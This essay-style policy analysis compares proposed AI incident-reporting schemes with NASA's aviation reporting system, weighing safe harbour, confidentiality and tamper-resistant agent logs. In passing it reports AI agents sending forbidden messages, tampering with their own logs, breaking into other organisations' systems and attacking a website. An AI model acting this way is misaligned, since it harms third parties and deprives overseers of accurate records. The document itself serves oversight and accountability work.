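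FLARE-AI, released in July, is for people who find problems in AI systems that they did not build. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes its online form, which has six required questions and up to 30 optional ones. Anyone can use the form to report a flaw or incident in any general-purpose AI system, and it prepares one report for all the developers, security bodies and databases concerned. Without it, a researcher who finds a trick that works on a dozen companies' models might spend a day or more filling in separate forms. But FLARE-AI is still a demonstration, and only a few organisations have agreed to receive its reports.

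| Scheme | Who reports | Who receives | Protection for the sender | Do near misses count? | Are lessons published? | Must anyone act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Pilots, controllers and other individuals | NASA | Identity removed, FAA cannot use the report, waiver of sanction | Yes | Yes | No |
| October guidance | Companies that train or test agents | Affected parties, three agencies, the public | No new legal immunity | Yes | If companies choose | No |
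| SAFE (draft) | Member organisations | SAFE and affected organisations | Confidentiality, no safe harbour | Some | Yes, with exceptions | Members owe an update on repairs |
| FLARE-AI (demonstration) | Anyone | A few organisations so far | No legal immunity | Yes | Up to each recipient | No |
| SB 53 | Developers, and the public if they wish | State emergency office | Exempt from public-records law, no immunity | Mostly no | Individual reports are not | No outside investigation required |
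| EU AI Act | AI companies | Regulators | No immunity | No | No routine sharing required | No outside investigation required |

### What a company stands to lose

Pilots who report to NASA mainly want to protect their licences, and the FAA can offer that protection because it decides whether to revoke a licence. No single body can protect an AI company from all the consequences of reporting. Hoefer points out that a candid report may show what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which could help a plaintiff, a regulator or a prosecutor. Even if every regulator promised leniency, customers could still leave and rivals could still study the report for technical secrets.

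Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power, medicine and rail. They call ASRS the "gold standard" for voluntary reporting to a non-regulator, but doubt that it would suit AI. Competition may discourage developers from sharing information, and general-purpose AI can cause harm in almost any industry. Some of the FAA's other programmes also depend on trade unions, which hardly exist at AI companies.

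They cite the railways as a warning. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a reporting system modelled on ASRS and also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 US railroads joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. So a trusted recipient is not enough if companies have to opt in and see little benefit. This is only one example, but SAFE would also depend on companies choosing to join.

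ASRS avoids some of this difficulty because individuals can report without their employer's agreement. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers. An AI scheme could likewise take reports from engineers and testers. At OpenAI, some of them knew about the agents' forbidden messages weeks before the company's leaders did. SB 53 helps a little by protecting employees who report certain risks, but engineers have no licence to protect, as pilots do, so they would need another reason to report.

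### No counterpart to NASA

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, points out in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that SAFE has no neutral public body like NASA to receive reports. The draft says that no single company should control SAFE's findings, but SAFE is built around the participating organisations, and governments could join only as "non-controlling observers". A company might therefore be admitting its mistakes to a body in which its competitors have a say.

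NIST comes closer, because it writes standards and does not regulate AI companies. Wei and Heim note that agencies without regulatory power tend to be better insulated from political pressure. But PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at NIST's AI centre, which helped write the October guidance, were informally reporting to a White House office. A company that fears the White House task force may not want to confide in those staff.

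The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presents ASRS as a model, but wrongly describes it as a system for analysing and responding to "flight accidents", which ASRS excludes. The mistake matters because most of the events on SAFE's list, such as break-ins and breaches of confidential data, have already affected someone else. US aviation investigates accidents publicly and reserves confidentiality for reports of lesser events. SAFE would keep reports of both confidential, at least at first.

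### Agent logs as flight data

Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that SAFE follows NASA's system, where investigators can use data from an aircraft's flight recorder. That sounds more like a crash investigation, since ASRS reports are people's written accounts. Recorded data is still a good comparison, because the harness, the software that runs an agent and gives it tools, can record everything the agent does. SAFE's members would have to preserve the agent's instructions, its actions, and the permissions and credentials it used.

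AI companies could use logs as airlines use flight-data monitoring, because logs, like flight data, also cover the runs on which nothing went wrong. The October guidance advises companies to give agents a strict list of places they may connect to, and to send any traffic through a monitored gateway. A company that did this could count every attempt to connect somewhere else, much as an airline counts the times its flights exceed set limits, and divide by the number of runs. If the rate doubled with a new model, that would be a warning even if the gateway had blocked every attempt.

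Logs are useful only if someone checks them. Anthropic's logs contained evidence of break-ins for months before anyone at the company noticed, whereas airlines routinely use software to analyze their flight data.

The logs must also be accurate. Unlike an aircraft, which does not alter its flight recorder, an AI agent can tamper with its logs, as OpenAI's agents did. Matias and Zhang argue that some training methods reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this. The agencies therefore ask for tamper-resistant logs. Logs are presumably safest on a system that the agent cannot reach. When people download open models and run them on their own computers, the developer may have no logs at all.

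Companies may also be reluctant to keep such records. Most US airlines with early monitoring programmes soon destroyed their detailed flight data, partly because they feared lawsuits, and an AI company's lawyers could likewise advise it to delete its records. That is a good argument for GovAI's proposal to specify what developers must preserve.

### Voluntary or mandatory reporting

People who want compulsory reporting point out that a voluntary system reveals only what companies choose to share. Google DeepMind, Meta and others disclosed no similar failures in July, but KQED notes that they may still have had some. Meta has since disclosed one.

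Mandatory reporting has worked in some other fields. Wei and Heim cite a study of US state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. Complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average where these laws applied, possibly because companies became more careful. But some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies stayed silent even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. California's exclusion of safety evaluations could create a similar loophole if companies describe more of their activity as evaluation.

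Voluntary reports can still be more candid than the law demands. In September, OpenAI published its own framework for reporting misalignment, along with six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, describes a case from October in which agents tested by a small company, Trajectory Labs, attacked the website of the research group Epoch AI. Both organisations published detailed accounts on the same day, though no regulator had asked for them. Neely thinks each was open because it knew the other would publish. That pressure is absent when the victim hasn't noticed the attack, as with the first break-ins Anthropic found.

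Near misses are the hardest events to cover with compulsory reporting, because they are numerous and difficult to define. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A rule that covered every blocked connection would overwhelm a regulator with reports, and a vague rule would let companies decide that nothing qualified. Wei and Heim describe how carmakers used unclear wording to avoid handing over documents about defects.

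*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), published before any of these incidents, proposed combining compulsory and voluntary reporting. US aviation works this way, with compulsory reports to the NTSB and voluntary ones to NASA. Wei and Heim add that a system meant for learning usually needs to be separate from one meant for punishment, since the threat of a fine discourages the reports needed for learning. GovAI would instead make reports of near misses compulsory and protect the companies that send them, which is closer to Denmark's 2001 law.

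### Safe harbour or liability

SAFE offers no safe harbour (legal protection for companies that report). Its backers expect companies to take part anyway, because cybersecurity firms already share information about threats. An Nvidia executive told Axios there had been "very little pushback", but this is weak evidence because no company had yet had to file a damaging report. It is also easier for a company to share information about an outside attacker than to admit that its own agent carried out an attack.

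*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers pay money in advance and get it back gradually if they report in good faith. In November, Emergent, a company that sells AI software, published an unconfirmed report, *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, citing an unnamed official who said the White House task force had urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report critical incidents. If the report is accurate, this would be the nearest American counterpart to the FAA's waiver, though it would not stop victims from suing.

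A commenter on Accascina's article thought it would be hard to persuade lawmakers to offer AI companies immunity after a summer of containment failures. The commenter added that controllers can watch an aircraft on radar whether or not the pilot reports, whereas the public knew nothing about the AI incidents until a company disclosed them. An authority that cannot discover a violation itself has little to offer in exchange for a confession. Accascina called this a very good point, and replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record where none exists.

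A waiver as narrow as the FAA's, which never applies after an accident, might be easier to defend. A similar rule for AI could spare a company a fine for a near miss it reported promptly, but leave it fully liable when its agents broke into someone else's computers. Regulators would also need their own ways to find unreported cases, such as inspecting logs, or companies would have little reason to report.

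### Confidential or public reports

Confidentiality can encourage candour, and some details are dangerous to publish. Wei and Heim distinguish between hazards, which people need to hear about to learn, and security weaknesses, which an attacker could exploit. AI incidents often involve both. California has exempted reports of critical incidents from public-records requests, according to the text of the bill.

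Leading developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have already agreed to share vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities with one another. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear how they were using the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the developers' association, favours sending useful information quickly to "the right sets of actors", but it is difficult to decide who they are. OpenAI's public announcement prompted Anthropic to search its logs. A confidential report would have done so only if somebody had passed the warning on to Anthropic.

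Accascina's rule is to keep reports confidential and make the lessons public, as NASA does. Exceptions would be narrow, documented and temporary, and the company concerned could correct errors but would not decide alone whether publication was safe. But removing identifying details would be much harder than it is for NASA. A report of a misheard clearance could come from any of thousands of pilots, whereas only a handful of companies train the most capable agents, so anyone in the industry could probably guess which of them had sent a detailed account of a break-in. Near misses inside a company's own systems would be easier to disguise, because no victim could recognise the story.
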